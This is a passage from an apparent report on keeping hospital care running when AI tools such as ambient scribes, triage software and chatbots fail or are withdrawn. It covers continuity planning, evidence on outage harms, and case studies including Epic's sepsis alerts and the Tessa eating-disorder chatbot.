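Each patient area holds enough paper forms for eight hours of orders, drug administration and tests. Managers announce the outage through a channel that does not share the EHR's infrastructure, such as a mobile-phone call tree, because email and internet phones may be down too. A written policy, with a paper copy on every unit, names who is in charge on the clinical and technical sides. Staff do unannounced drills at least once a year, since some may never have worked on paper. After the outage, staff enter the orders as coded data, scan the remaining paperwork, and match temporary patient numbers to permanent records.

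AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Guidance for Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2017), the consensus advice of a group of academic medical centres, recommends drills on different shifts and at weekends, and carts stocked with forms, labels and wristbands. It also suggests simplifying notes, reducing services and cancelling elective procedures when staff can't keep up. One risk manager describes an eight-hour outage that also disrupted the hospital's incident-reporting system. The hospital had no paper version of the incident form, and managers learned only three days later that a patient had received the wrong drug.

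### When only the model fails

Most of these supplies, such as paper forms and a read-only copy of the record, aren't needed when only an ambient scribe fails, because clinicians can still open the record and type in it. For the same reason, staff might not declare a downtime, even though ONC counts the loss of part of an EHR as unavailability. The first sign of the failure may be clinics running late. If a clinic raised its bookings from 18 to 20 visits a day when the scribe arrived, it will still have 20 visits booked without the time the scribe saved.

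The person who stops the scribe should therefore also declare a downtime for it, which starts the continuity plan. The hospital also needs an alarm for when the scribe fails without anyone stopping it. For slow EHRs, ONC suggests requesting a test patient's order every minute and declaring a downtime if the average response time over an hour exceeds five seconds. A hospital could adapt this by sending a short test recording through the scribe every few minutes. This would reveal missing or slow drafts, but not the lost negations in the running example.

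AMC PSO advises that saying which systems still work can be as important as saying which don't. On Wednesday, the first announcement should also say that the record, orders and prescriptions work normally, and when the next update will come. Otherwise some clinicians may switch to paper, leaving the chart split between paper and the electronic record.

When an automated background check is switched off, staff need a substitute for it as well as a notice that it is off. A nurse quoted by AMC PSO describes a patient who started warfarin, a blood thinner, during an EHR outage. The patient already took a cholesterol drug that strengthens warfarin's effect, but no alert appeared and blood results came back slowly. The patient developed bleeding in the gut. The pharmacy later set up close monitoring of high-risk drugs for use in outages. A hospital that switches off an AI infection screen needs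 a similar arrangement, with a named person to run it.

### A plan for three tools

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide requires a documented manual fallback for every AI system in a critical workflow. Under the guide, hospitals should also assess what happens if the system is unavailable for an hour, a day, three days or a week. The guide does not specify a fallback for each tool. The plan below is a proposal based on reasoning, and its figures are invented. In the plan, "triage support" means software that sorts patients' messages by urgency.

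| | Scribe | Message drafting | Triage support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum task to preserve | A note with key findings, drug changes and plan, finished the same day | A same-day reply to any message that could change care | A trained person reads every new message within 30 minutes |
| Who does it | The clinician who saw the patient | Nurses and clinicians, using approved templates | Triage nurses, using written rules |
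| Capacity lost each day | 20 notes × 4 minutes = 80 minutes per clinician | 20 replies × 1 minute = 20 minutes per clinician | 300 messages × 1 minute = 5 nurse-hours |
| What can wait | Full histories, billing detail, routine letters | Administrative questions, explanations of normal results | Sorting routine messages by department |
| When to reduce bookings | Notes from one day are unfinished the next morning | Replies that affect care are still waiting at closing time | Messages wait over 30 minutes and no more nurses are free |

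Losing message drafting could have a larger effect than the table suggests. If drafts caused the whole 32% drop in follow-up messages at Memorial Hermann, losing the drafts would increase those messages by 47% (1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47).

Triage support needs the fastest replacement. Without one, messages may wait in order of arrival, and a report of chest pain could have 100 routine requests ahead of it. One nurse reading a message a minute would take 100 minutes to reach it. Four nurses would take 25 minutes, just within the limit, so the plan has to move nurses to the inbox as soon as the tool stops. Some of them will come from routine appointments, so a fault in the tool can be a reason to cut bookings.

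Switching to other software takes preparation too. *Adoption Strategies and Workarounds in the Evolution of Information Infrastructures* describes how Scottish clinicians telephoned or emailed designated support teams when a shared summary of patients' key information was unavailable. After Adastra, a system used in out-of-hours care, went down in 2022, staff had to learn the hospital system TrakCare, and the health board and TrakCare's vendor had to agree on access. A hospital that names a second triage tool in its plan should give nurses accounts and training before they need it.

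A neighbouring hospital may not be able to help either. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* describes a large English teaching hospital that could not receive pathology results electronically for three weeks in 2016 because the system failed at the neighbouring hospital that did its laboratory work. Both hospitals were affected. Similarly, two hospitals that buy triage support from the same vendor could lose it on the same day. The case also shows that one system can be down for far longer than the eight hours for which hospitals stock paper forms.

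### Eighty minutes a day

The scribe example, also invented, shows how a hospital might choose between overtime, shorter notes and fewer visits. Each of the 400 clinicians sees 20 patients in a ten-hour day, or one every 30 minutes including the note. Correcting the scribe's draft takes two minutes and typing a full note takes six, so each clinician needs 80 more minutes a day without the scribe. On Wednesday the stop comes two hours into the clinic day, so 16 visits remain and the extra work is 64 minutes for each clinician.

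Across the health system, 80 minutes each adds up to 533 hours a day, or about 67 eight-hour shifts. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to keep enough staff to run the manual fallback for a defined period. Few health systems could find 67 extra clinicians overnight, so the plan has to reduce the work as well. The table compares four responses for a full day.

| Response | Extra time per clinician | Visits postponed |
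|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 80 minutes | None |
| Shorter notes that take four minutes each | 40 minutes | None |
| Fewer visits, with full notes | None | 3 per clinician, or 1,200 in all |
| Shorter notes and one visit fewer | 8 minutes | 1 per clinician, or 400 in all |

**Overtime** preserves, in principle, every appointment and every detail. But clinicians write the last notes when they are tired and have seen several other patients since the appointment. A patient who goes to the emergency department that evening may arrive before the note does. One late evening may be tolerable, but over five clinic days the extra work adds up to six hours and 40 minutes per clinician.

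**Shorter notes** make it more likely that the next person to read them will miss something. AMC PSO suggests a simple format that records what the patient reports, what the clinician finds, the assessment and the plan. The hospital should decide beforehand what a short note must include, such as drug changes, allergies, follow-up and important symptoms the patient denied. Otherwise, a clinician in a hurry might leave out "no chest pain", the kind of detail the faulty scribe was getting wrong.

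**Fewer visits** leave enough time for the patients who are seen, but the others wait longer, and the danger depends on who they are. If a clerk cancels the last three appointments of each day, someone with a new lump may lose their appointment while a routine check goes ahead. A clinician or nurse should choose which visits to postpone, though this takes time. Postponing visits on the day of the stop is usually too late, because patients may already be on their way.

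For a stop that lasts more than a day, the combined response looks safest. It avoids most of the overtime and postpones a third as many visits as writing full notes would. On Wednesday, clinicians can use the short format and stay about half an hour late (16 visits × 2 minutes), then see one fewer patient each day from Thursday. For an outage of an hour, which adds about eight minutes to each clinician's work, leaving the bookings alone would be better.

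These choices depend heavily on the assumption that typing adds four minutes to each note. The daily loss is 40 minutes if typing adds only two minutes per note and 160 if it adds eight. Clinicians who have used a scribe for years may also type more slowly than they used to. Each hospital therefore needs to time its own staff.

### Eight hours at King's College Hospital

King's College Hospital in London had to use its continuity plan when the information system in a large intensive care unit failed for eight hours (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019, abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*). Under the plan, staff could open an offline copy of the charts on any computer connected to the network if the system's server failed. If the whole network failed, they could print the charts from designated backup computers.

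The plan achieved its main purpose, as staff moved to paper, kept the service running and returned to the computer system in a controlled way. But only parts of the network had failed, which made it hard to tell whether the fault was in the network or the main server. The hospital also had no general continuity plan, only the unit's own. Both problems delayed the diagnosis and the move to paper, and made the read-only data less reliable.

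The day shift handed over to the night shift during the outage, and knowledge of key events and patient data was lost. Lalmahomed and colleagues concluded that the handover should have prompted an earlier decision to use paper. Copying the prescriptions was slow and error-prone, and it occupied the informatics team during the outage. The account covers one unit and relies on the informatics team's own debriefs. It gives no count of errors or injured patients.

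A failure in an ambient scribe could be hard to diagnose, because the fault may lie in the phone app, the transcription software, the gateway or the model. Clinicians don't need to know which before they start typing, so a hospital could set a limit of, say, 15 minutes without drafts, after which a clinic switches to manual notes. AMC PSO advises making critical decisions before a change of shift. On a ward, a doctor who goes home with five unwritten notes may be the only person with a full account of those patients.

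### Practising without the model

The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants acceptance testing to include downtime drills and manual fallback before a tool goes live. Each deployment must also have a rollback plan and documented contingency operations. Once the tool is live, the hospital must test the fallback at least once a year, and staff who may need it must show they can carry it out.

The guide allows either live drills or tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a scenario. Talking through a scribe failure would reveal a missing phone number, but not that notes take ten minutes instead of six. King's had tested its plan from end to end, yet the real outage still revealed many problems that the tests had missed. Lalmahomed and colleagues recommend scheduled simulations that closely copy real conditions.

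A hospital could switch off the scribe in one clinic on an ordinary busy afternoon without warning. Observers would time the notes, check them for missing drug changes and record how late the clinic ran. This would test how the staff cope, whereas a test at a quiet hour mainly shows whether the switch works. If each clinic has 20 of the 400 clinicians, one drill a year would take 20 years to reach everyone. A drill every two or three weeks, in a different clinic each time, would reach them all within a year. Because a live drill can cause mistakes, a supervisor should be able to end it immediately.

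Some drills should turn off several tools at once, since tools that share a model can fail together. In its guide, the council asks hospitals to plan for this and to trace how one failure spreads, for example from a triage agent to the agents that manage beds and staffing. In the invented plan above, each clinician loses 100 minutes a day when the scribe and message drafting are both off. The nurses who would help with replies may already be reading the triage inbox. The backup plans for the three tools can each look adequate alone but rely on the same nurse.

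Clinics may also need help from someone who understands both the software and the clinical work. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* describes how ECU Health, a rural US health system, responded to the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage. ECU Health relied partly on clinical informaticists, who work between clinical and computing teams and were already placed across its practice settings. The lessons it drew included drilling the response teams regularly and having a backup means of communication.

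### Clearing the backlog

A stop leaves unfinished notes, unprocessed recordings and postponed visits, and each can harm patients after the scribe returns. AMC PSO recommends starting recovery as soon as the downtime begins. For a scribe, this could mean that each clinic starts a list of unwritten notes in the first hour, so nobody has to reconstruct it later.

If 400 clinicians each leave three notes until the next morning, 1,200 patients have no record overnight of that day's visit. Clinicians should first finish the notes for patients with a new drug, an urgent referral or a pending test result. They should enter drug changes as orders during the visit, because the ordering system still works and can check them for allergies and interactions. A drug change typed into a note the next day may not trigger those checks. A late note should show when the visit took place and when the clinician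 wrote the note.

Recordings that queue up during an outage can take much longer to clear than the outage lasted. Suppose the scribe fails for two hours while the app keeps recording, leaving 1,600 visits in the queue. If the restored service can draft 1,000 notes an hour while 800 new recordings arrive, it clears only 200 old ones an hour and needs eight hours of clinic time to catch up. By then, many clinicians will have typed their own notes, and a late draft could contradict them. The software should therefore hold back any draft for a visit that already has a signed note.

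Jobs that people took over from an agent need the same check, or the agent may book an appointment or send a referral a second time. ONC warns that carelessly stopping and restarting the connections between systems can lose or corrupt data in transit without alerting users. It advises staff to make sure nothing is waiting in a connection before they stop or restart it.

Postponed visits take longest to clear. If each clinician sees three fewer patients a day for three days, nine visits per clinician are waiting when the scribe is restored. At one extra visit a day, that backlog takes nine clinic days to clear. If clinicians instead write shorter notes during the outage and postpone only one visit a day, it takes three. Adding more visits each day would clear the backlog sooner but leave clinicians less time to check the newly restored scribe's drafts.

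## How much harm does losing the system do?

Published studies of ambient scribes measure time, workload and burnout among clinicians who gain the tool, not what happens to patients when a hospital takes it away. Any estimate of that harm has to rely on indirect evidence from outages of whole record systems, which show how bad a sudden loss can be, and from the measured benefits of scribes, which show what clinicians lose when one stops.

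### When the whole record system fails

The clearest evidence on deaths comes from ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks a hospital out of its own systems until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched attacks on US hospitals with claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier version (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

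The team compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had gone home in the five weeks before it. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker, and at matched hospitals that were not attacked, their death rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than that of those who had gone home. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was about 1.2 points wider. Adjusting for patients' health and type of admission changed this estimate to 1.27 points, about a third of the average death rate of 3.74%. A second comparison, with hospitals that were attacked later, gave 1.40 points.

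The lower estimate means about 13 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients in hospital when an attack began, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 21. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the estimate to about 11.5 per 1,000 and makes it less certain. The earlier version of the study found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died may therefore have had only weeks to live even without the attack, although the study could also have missed a real effect.

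Attacked hospitals also treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week, and volume recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found a smaller fall in England during the 2017 attack, with about 6% fewer admissions a day at each infected hospital.

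Outages without an attacker have attracted less research. Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) also pointed out this gap in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a comparison in which patients exposed to EHR downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room (12 extra minutes for someone who would normally spend two hours there) and 4% longer in hospital after surgery.

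The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 affected far more hospitals at once. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals that use Epic (34%). The researchers were already scanning the hospitals' internet-facing services when the outage began. They classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, including portals for viewing records, imaging systems and fetal monitors. More than half were either nonclinical, such as donation pages and test versions of software, or impossible to identify. Of the outages timed by scanning hospital networks, 58% ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than two days. The scans could detect that a service had stopped responding, but not whether staff had a workaround or whether a patient came to harm.

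### Why a scribe is a smaller loss

A hospital that loses only its scribe still has its test results, drug charts and scans, and losing those accounts for much of the danger in a wider outage. Safety reports from EHR downtime most often concern laboratory tests, followed by drugs, and in the ransomware study outpatient revenue fell most for imaging. The extra deaths were also among hospital inpatients, whereas most evidence on scribes comes from outpatient clinics, where a late note is less likely to delay urgent treatment. There is no known way to convert the figure of 13 deaths per 1,000 inpatients into one for losing a scribe, and the true number could be close to zero.

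The ransomware figures are a better guide to the harm of losing tools that decide who receives attention first. If one of these tools stops, an urgent message may wait, much as a patient may wait for a scan during a ransomware attack.

Losing a language model could in one respect be worse than an attack on a single hospital, because a failure at a large model provider could affect neighbouring hospitals at the same time and leave them less able to help. When a hospital was attacked, those nearby took in most of its displaced patients, and Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths at the nearby hospitals.

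### The time a scribe saves

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026) provides the largest multi-site estimate of the time clinicians could lose if an AI scribe is shut down. The study followed 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation than the trend among other clinicians would predict. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week. Their time in the health record outside working hours did not change significantly.

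These savings are much smaller than the 80 minutes a day assumed in the invented continuity plan. The table applies the measured savings to the same health system, with 400 clinicians and ten hours of scheduled care a day.

| Basis | Minutes lost per clinician each day | Hours lost across 400 clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Invented plan | 80 | 533 |
| Average adopter | 20 | 133 |
| Clinician who uses the scribe in at least half of visits | 34 | 228 |

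If clinicians lose 20 minutes a day, most clinics could probably absorb a short stop through overtime and shorter notes. If clinicians had each added only the average 0.49 visits a week, returning to the old schedule would mean about 40 fewer visits a day across the system, whereas the combined response in the invented plan postponed 400.

The average may still understate the harm of a sudden stop. Rotenstein and colleagues counted everyone with access as an adopter, including people who rarely used the tool. Clinicians who use it in every visit would lose more, and so would a clinic that has already filled the time saved with extra appointments. On the other hand, clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to adopt the tool, so those who expected to benefit may have been more likely to sign up.

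Randomised trials avoid that problem, but not all of them found that scribes save time. In one trial that Rotenstein and colleagues summarise, one vendor's scribe reduced documentation time by 9.5% and another's did not. A separate trial found a reduction in total EHR time but no significant change in work outside hours once the researchers had excluded extreme values. A clinic would lose little time by switching off an ineffective scribe.

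### Burnout and patients' health

Burnout may fall more than one would expect from the time saved. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports on 263 clinicians in six US health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The project had no control group, so enthusiasm for a new tool or other changes at work may explain part of the fall.

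Trials with control groups support some benefit from ambient scribes. In one trial described in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review covering 13 studies of these tools, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to DAX Copilot, Nabla or usual care. Physicians with either scribe reported a lighter workload. But the review rates the evidence as limited, because two products dominate it and the likely range of burnout results at a new site includes no improvement.

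Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the *JAMA* study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved was unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout. Clinicians may also value being able to look at the patient instead of the screen. If so, losing the scribe would make their work more tiring even if the clinic finished on time. Losing it for an afternoon is unlikely to cause burnout, but withdrawing it for months might bring some of the burnout back.

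None of these results measures deaths, complications or missed diagnoses. Patients could be harmed indirectly if tired clinicians make more mistakes or if postponed visits delay treatment, but no data support estimating that harm by multiplying minutes saved by an assumed error rate.

A crossover trial, in which each participant works under different arrangements in turn, could help measure the harm of losing the system. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes a crossover trial in which two scribes reduced burnout and note time. If such a trial included a period without any scribe after a period with one, researchers could time the notes and check them for omissions. They would need far more visits to detect a change in patients' health.

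### Can clinicians still do the work themselves?

Using the measured savings to estimate the harm of losing the system also assumes that clinicians can still write notes as well as they did before. The scribe trials measured time and workload, so they cannot show whether clinicians have become worse at writing notes unaided.

Many adopters still get regular practice at writing notes without the scribe. In the *JAMA* study, 577 of the 1,809 adopters used it in at least half of their notes and 780 used it in fewer than half. The vendor or hospital could not supply figures for the other 452. Mass General Brigham gives the share of frequent users as 32%, which counts everyone with unknown use as infrequent, but the share is 43% among those with known use. Hospitals should watch the skills of these frequent users most closely.

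Trainees are a separate concern because a doctor who learned to document with a scribe has no earlier skill to recover. Only 37 of the 670 residents in the study had adopted a scribe, so the study offers little evidence about trainees who use one. A hospital could require residents to write some notes unaided, as it might require them to practise a procedure they rarely perform.

Evidence that physicians lose skill at reading images is not enough to show that they also lose skill at writing notes. Finding a small abnormality on a scan depends on trained perception, and the task is much the same with or without software. Writing a note depends more on deciding what matters in a conversation, and clinicians who use drafting software still make those decisions while they question and examine the patient. But correcting a draft is easier than composing a note from memory, and someone who has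 relied on drafts for years may no longer keep a mental list of what to record, such as the symptoms a patient denied.

To test whether using a scribe erodes clinicians' note-writing skills, researchers could ask them to write notes from recorded visits before they receive a scribe and again after a year of using it. Clinicians without a scribe would do the same. A decline only among the scribe users would suggest a loss of skill. Without the second group, the comparison would be less convincing, because staff, patients and workload also change over a year. Researchers should also measure speed and content separately, because a clinic can handle slow typing by scheduling fewer visits, but clinicians who leave out symptoms need retraining.

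### When one failure spreads

A team that keeps all its skills can still struggle after a shutdown if the hospital has rebuilt its services around the software. For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 35 people who worked on health-care AI in England, including 17 regulators, seven technology developers and six clinicians. The 40 interviews took place between August 2019 and August 2021.

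The participants feared what Macrae calls failure cascades, in which one failure spreads quickly through a patient's care with few chances to intervene. For instance, a clinic might use AI to report a scan within seconds, while the patient is still in the room, when the result used to take weeks. If the AI stops, the clinic may no longer have the staff or appointments to return to the old arrangement, and another product may not fit. The same could happen if the software company closed.

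Macrae uses the term "failure isolator" for a feature that keeps such a failure from spreading. His participants wanted each AI system to have a clearly specified function and regular safety audits, so that staff could identify a failure before it spread.

The harm also depends on whether the AI replaces a person's work or adds a check to it. A manager told Macrae that he wanted AI to help spot errors in scans that people had already read. Losing such a tool returns patients to the standard of care they had before it. If the AI has taken over the reading, losing it may leave the scans unread.

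The interviews show what experienced people worried about, but they do not measure how often cascades occur. They were mostly about AI for medical images and predate the language-model tools now in hospitals. Still, the mechanism is easy to reproduce with language models.

Suppose a model reads 200 radiology reports a day and passes the ten with worrying incidental findings to a booking agent. One morning the model stops, and the agent receives an empty list. The agent raises no error, because an empty list could also mean that nobody needs an appointment. The follow-up clinic gives the unfilled slots to other patients. When staff discover the fault three days later, they have 600 unread reports, about 30 patients who need appointments and no free slots.

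A small change would contain the failure. The model could send the agent a count of the reports it received and the findings it flagged. Zero findings from 200 reports would be unusual, and zero reports on a working day would show that the feed had failed. The agent would then alert a named person and hold the clinic's slots. Staff would still have to read the reports, but they would start on the first day.

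Isolators have drawbacks. Holding slots for patients who may not need them leaves some appointments unused, and keeping functions narrow prevents a hospital from automating a whole sequence of tasks. Some delays are also easier to recover from than others. Clinicians in Macrae's study preferred to use AI for conditions where a missed case would have several more chances to be detected. A three-day delay probably matters little for an incidental finding that needs a scan in six months, but a delay of three hours could be disastrous for a suspected stroke.

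### Which uses would be most dangerous to lose?

The ranking below orders uses of language models by how much harm their loss would do, from most to least. It is a judgement, since no study compares these uses directly. It assumes that the tool is in routine use, stops without warning and has no prepared replacement. The order depends on how soon a patient could come to harm, whether staff would notice the loss and how easily someone could take over the work.

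| Use | How soon harm could follow | Would staff notice? | Who could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patient chat about symptoms | Minutes | Perhaps not, if patients simply leave the chat | Nurses, if enough are on duty |
| 2. Triage of patients' messages | Minutes to hours | Only if they see that sorting has stopped | Triage nurses, who may have other work |
| 3. Agents that change drugs, referrals or appointments | Hours to weeks | Often not, because the unfinished step may be in another system | Staff, once they know which jobs are unfinished |
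| 4. Background screens for infections or incidental findings | Hours to months | Often not, because no alert looks the same as no problem | People reading the charts, if anyone still has time |
| 5. Order suggestions | Hours to days | Not always, if the clinician expects the queue to fill | The clinician, after a clear notice |
| 6. Ambient scribe | Hours to days | Yes, usually by the end of the visit | The clinician who saw the patient |
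| 7. Chart summaries | Hours, if a rushed clinician misses something | Yes | The clinician, by reading the chart |
| 8. Drafts of routine messages | Rarely soon | Yes | The person who would have edited the draft |

A use can rank much higher or lower depending on how a clinic relies on it. A triage tool that only double-checks decisions nurses have already made would rank near the bottom. An ambient scribe would rank above order suggestions in an urgent-care clinic that had used all the time the scribe saved to see more patients, especially if the app stored the only account of each visit and lost its recordings when it failed.

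## What happened when health services switched such systems off?

Health services rarely publish accounts of switching off AI systems, and the fullest accounts concern older algorithms or products outside hospitals. The table compares four cases: Epic's sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan's hospital, a chatbot called Tessa at a US eating-disorder charity, a staffing forecast at UW Health in Wisconsin, and Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic withdrew from all its customers.

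| | Michigan, 2020 | Tessa, 2023 | UW Health, by 2022 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Older algorithm | Scripted chatbot with an added generative feature | Older algorithm | Large language model |
| Trigger | Nurses reported too many alerts | A user sent screenshots of dieting advice | The hospital no longer needed the forecast | A US government order |
| Time before the stop | 3–4 weeks after the first COVID-19 admission | About seven months after the first known complaint | No fault to detect | Three days after launch |
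| What stopped | The alerts, but apparently not the scoring | The whole chatbot | The forecast | The model, for every customer |
| What took over | Presumably clinicians' own judgement | Online resources, with the human helpline closing | More doctors on the normal rota | Other models |
| Did it return? | Probably | Not by June 2023 | No | Yes, after about 18 days, with a stricter filter |

### Too many sepsis alerts in Michigan

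When COVID-19 patients arrived in spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported a rise in alerts from Epic's sepsis model that felt "untenable", and in April the hospital's committee for clinical AI stopped the alerts. The model scores each inpatient from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. The hospital's threshold for an alert is 6, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

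Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the patients a model learned from and the patients it now scores. The pandemic had changed what a fever indicated, because many feverish patients now had a virus instead of bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, add another possible cause, which is that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. The remaining patients were sicker, so even an accurate model would have flagged a larger share of them. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their data cannot show how much of the rise in alerts was due to model error.

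Across the 24 hospitals, which include Michigan's, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Because there were fewer patients, the total number of alerts hid the change at first. In the second week after the first case, the hospitals generated 911 alerts a day, no more than before the pandemic. In the third week the total was 1,042, only slightly above its earlier peak of 983, but the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 15%. A hospital that tracked the share would probably have noticed the change about a week sooner than one that tracked the total.

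Michigan seems to have silenced the alerts while the model kept scoring patients, since the study includes the hospital's scores up to 25 April. This is a useful way to stop a prediction tool, because staff can compare the hidden scores with what happens to patients before they turn the alerts back on. Neither paper mentions a replacement.

The pause probably did patients little harm, though this is an inference because neither paper on it compares sepsis care before and after. In a study of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018 and 2019, summarised by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). On these figures, only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis, and doctors may already have suspected some of those cases. The model appeared accurate when researchers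 included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

The model was therefore missing most sepsis cases well before the pandemic, but the hospital stopped the alerts only when there were too many of them. As with the faulty alerts in Boston, users reported extra alerts much more readily than missing ones. Researchers did publish the miss rate, but *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* points out that publication alone did not oblige Epic or its customers to respond by any set date.

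Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decided to "decommission" the model, while Wong and colleagues call the stop a pause. Karandeep Singh, who led the committee and co-wrote both papers, later described the alert threshold in the present tense, which suggests that the alerts returned. Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested that version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and still found a high alert burden, the problem that had led to the pause.

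### Tessa and the closing helpline

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders and wrote all its answers in advance. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered it to the public, and the company Cass ran it. In 2022 Cass added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity and that it would have refused.

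| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The head of another eating-disorder charity reports that Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks; the wording soon disappears |
| Early 2023 | According to Cass, NEDA reports an unsuitable answer from the generative feature, and Cass deals with it |
| 31 March 2023 | Thompson tells helpline volunteers that NEDA will move towards automated help, including Tessa |
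| 29 May 2023 | NEDA learns that Tessa has given Sharon Maxwell, who has had an eating disorder, advice on losing weight |
| 30 May 2023 | NEDA takes Tessa down "until further notice" |
| 1 June 2023 | Planned end of the helpline |

Tessa had told Maxwell that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. A focus on weight loss can feed an eating disorder, though the advice might sound harmless to most people. NEDA acted less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

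The earlier complaints had led only to fixes to individual answers. It is unclear how long the generative feature's fault went undetected, because Cass attributed the October advice to Tessa's script, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it. If Cass was right, restoring the scripted version in May would have left some of the bad advice in place. But if Fitzsimmons-Craft was right, restoring her team's version might have kept a safer service running, provided that Cass still had a copy.

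Switching off the whole chatbot avoided that question but left users with less help. Tessa went offline less than a week after NEDA announced its plan to replace the helpline's staff, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023). The helpline had run for more than 20 years and served tens of thousands of people a year. Gizmodo described its staff as a few full-time employees and many volunteers. After the shutdown, NEDA still offered an online screening tool and a map of resources, and said it was developing new programmes, but none of these could immediately replace a conversation with a person.

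Thompson later said that NEDA had made the two decisions separately and had never meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection. Tessa was a poor substitute, and in Gizmodo's tests it failed to respond to "I hate my body." Most of the lost support therefore came from closing the helpline, and leaving Tessa on would not have restored it. If NEDA had kept the helpline open while it tested Tessa for several months, it could have sent users back to people on the day it switched Tessa off. Nobody has published how many people looked for help that summer and did not find it.

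### Retiring a model that nobody needs

UW Health had a replacement in place before it removed the model. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) report ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. They use "retirement" only for removing a tool that has worked properly but that the hospital no longer needs, not for removing one because of errors.

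One retired model predicted unusually busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As the average number of patients rose, the hospital scheduled more doctors every day, which made both the extra shift and the forecast unnecessary. A small group responsible for each application meets on a fixed schedule to review whether it still performs well and is still needed.

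A planned retirement shows what a safe withdrawal looks like, but it provides little evidence about emergencies. The hospital had months to see the forecast losing its purpose, and switching it off changed nothing for patients. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that their committee may not know about AI embedded in a larger product whose vendor doesn't market it as an algorithm, in which case the committee can't schedule a review or shutdown.

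### When the reason is commercial

Most withdrawals that hospital executives describe in the trade press have little to do with immediate danger. In November, Bruce (2026) reported in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* that technology chiefs were dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic's own features had made redundant. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before it went live because installing it was harder than the vendor had promised, according to *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* in Becker's Hospital Review.

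A system dropped for commercial reasons may also have a clinical fault, which a list that recorded only "low use" could hide. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual navigator that was supposed to guide patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, which would be reason enough to cancel the contract. But in 90% of cases it also recommended urgent or emergency care when more suitable options were available. This error is less dangerous than telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home, but it sends patients to crowded emergency departments for no benefit.

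City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, stopped using a commercial AI tool for improving clinical documentation because of security and privacy concerns, and built its own. The stop was protective, though no one had reported a wrong output. Nebraska Medicine ended a pilot of an AI tool for the cancer registry that reached only about 80% accuracy (Bruce, 2026, in *The pilot we killed*). If that figure means that one entry in five was wrong, staff would have had to check every entry to find the errors, which could cancel much of the benefit.

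Health services do not always switch off a tool that performs poorly. John Muir Health in California kept several disappointing pilots running because the vendors were improving them in response to its feedback. This may be sensible for a tool that only wastes time, but one that puts false statements into charts can harm patients while the vendor works on the next version.

### A stop ordered from outside

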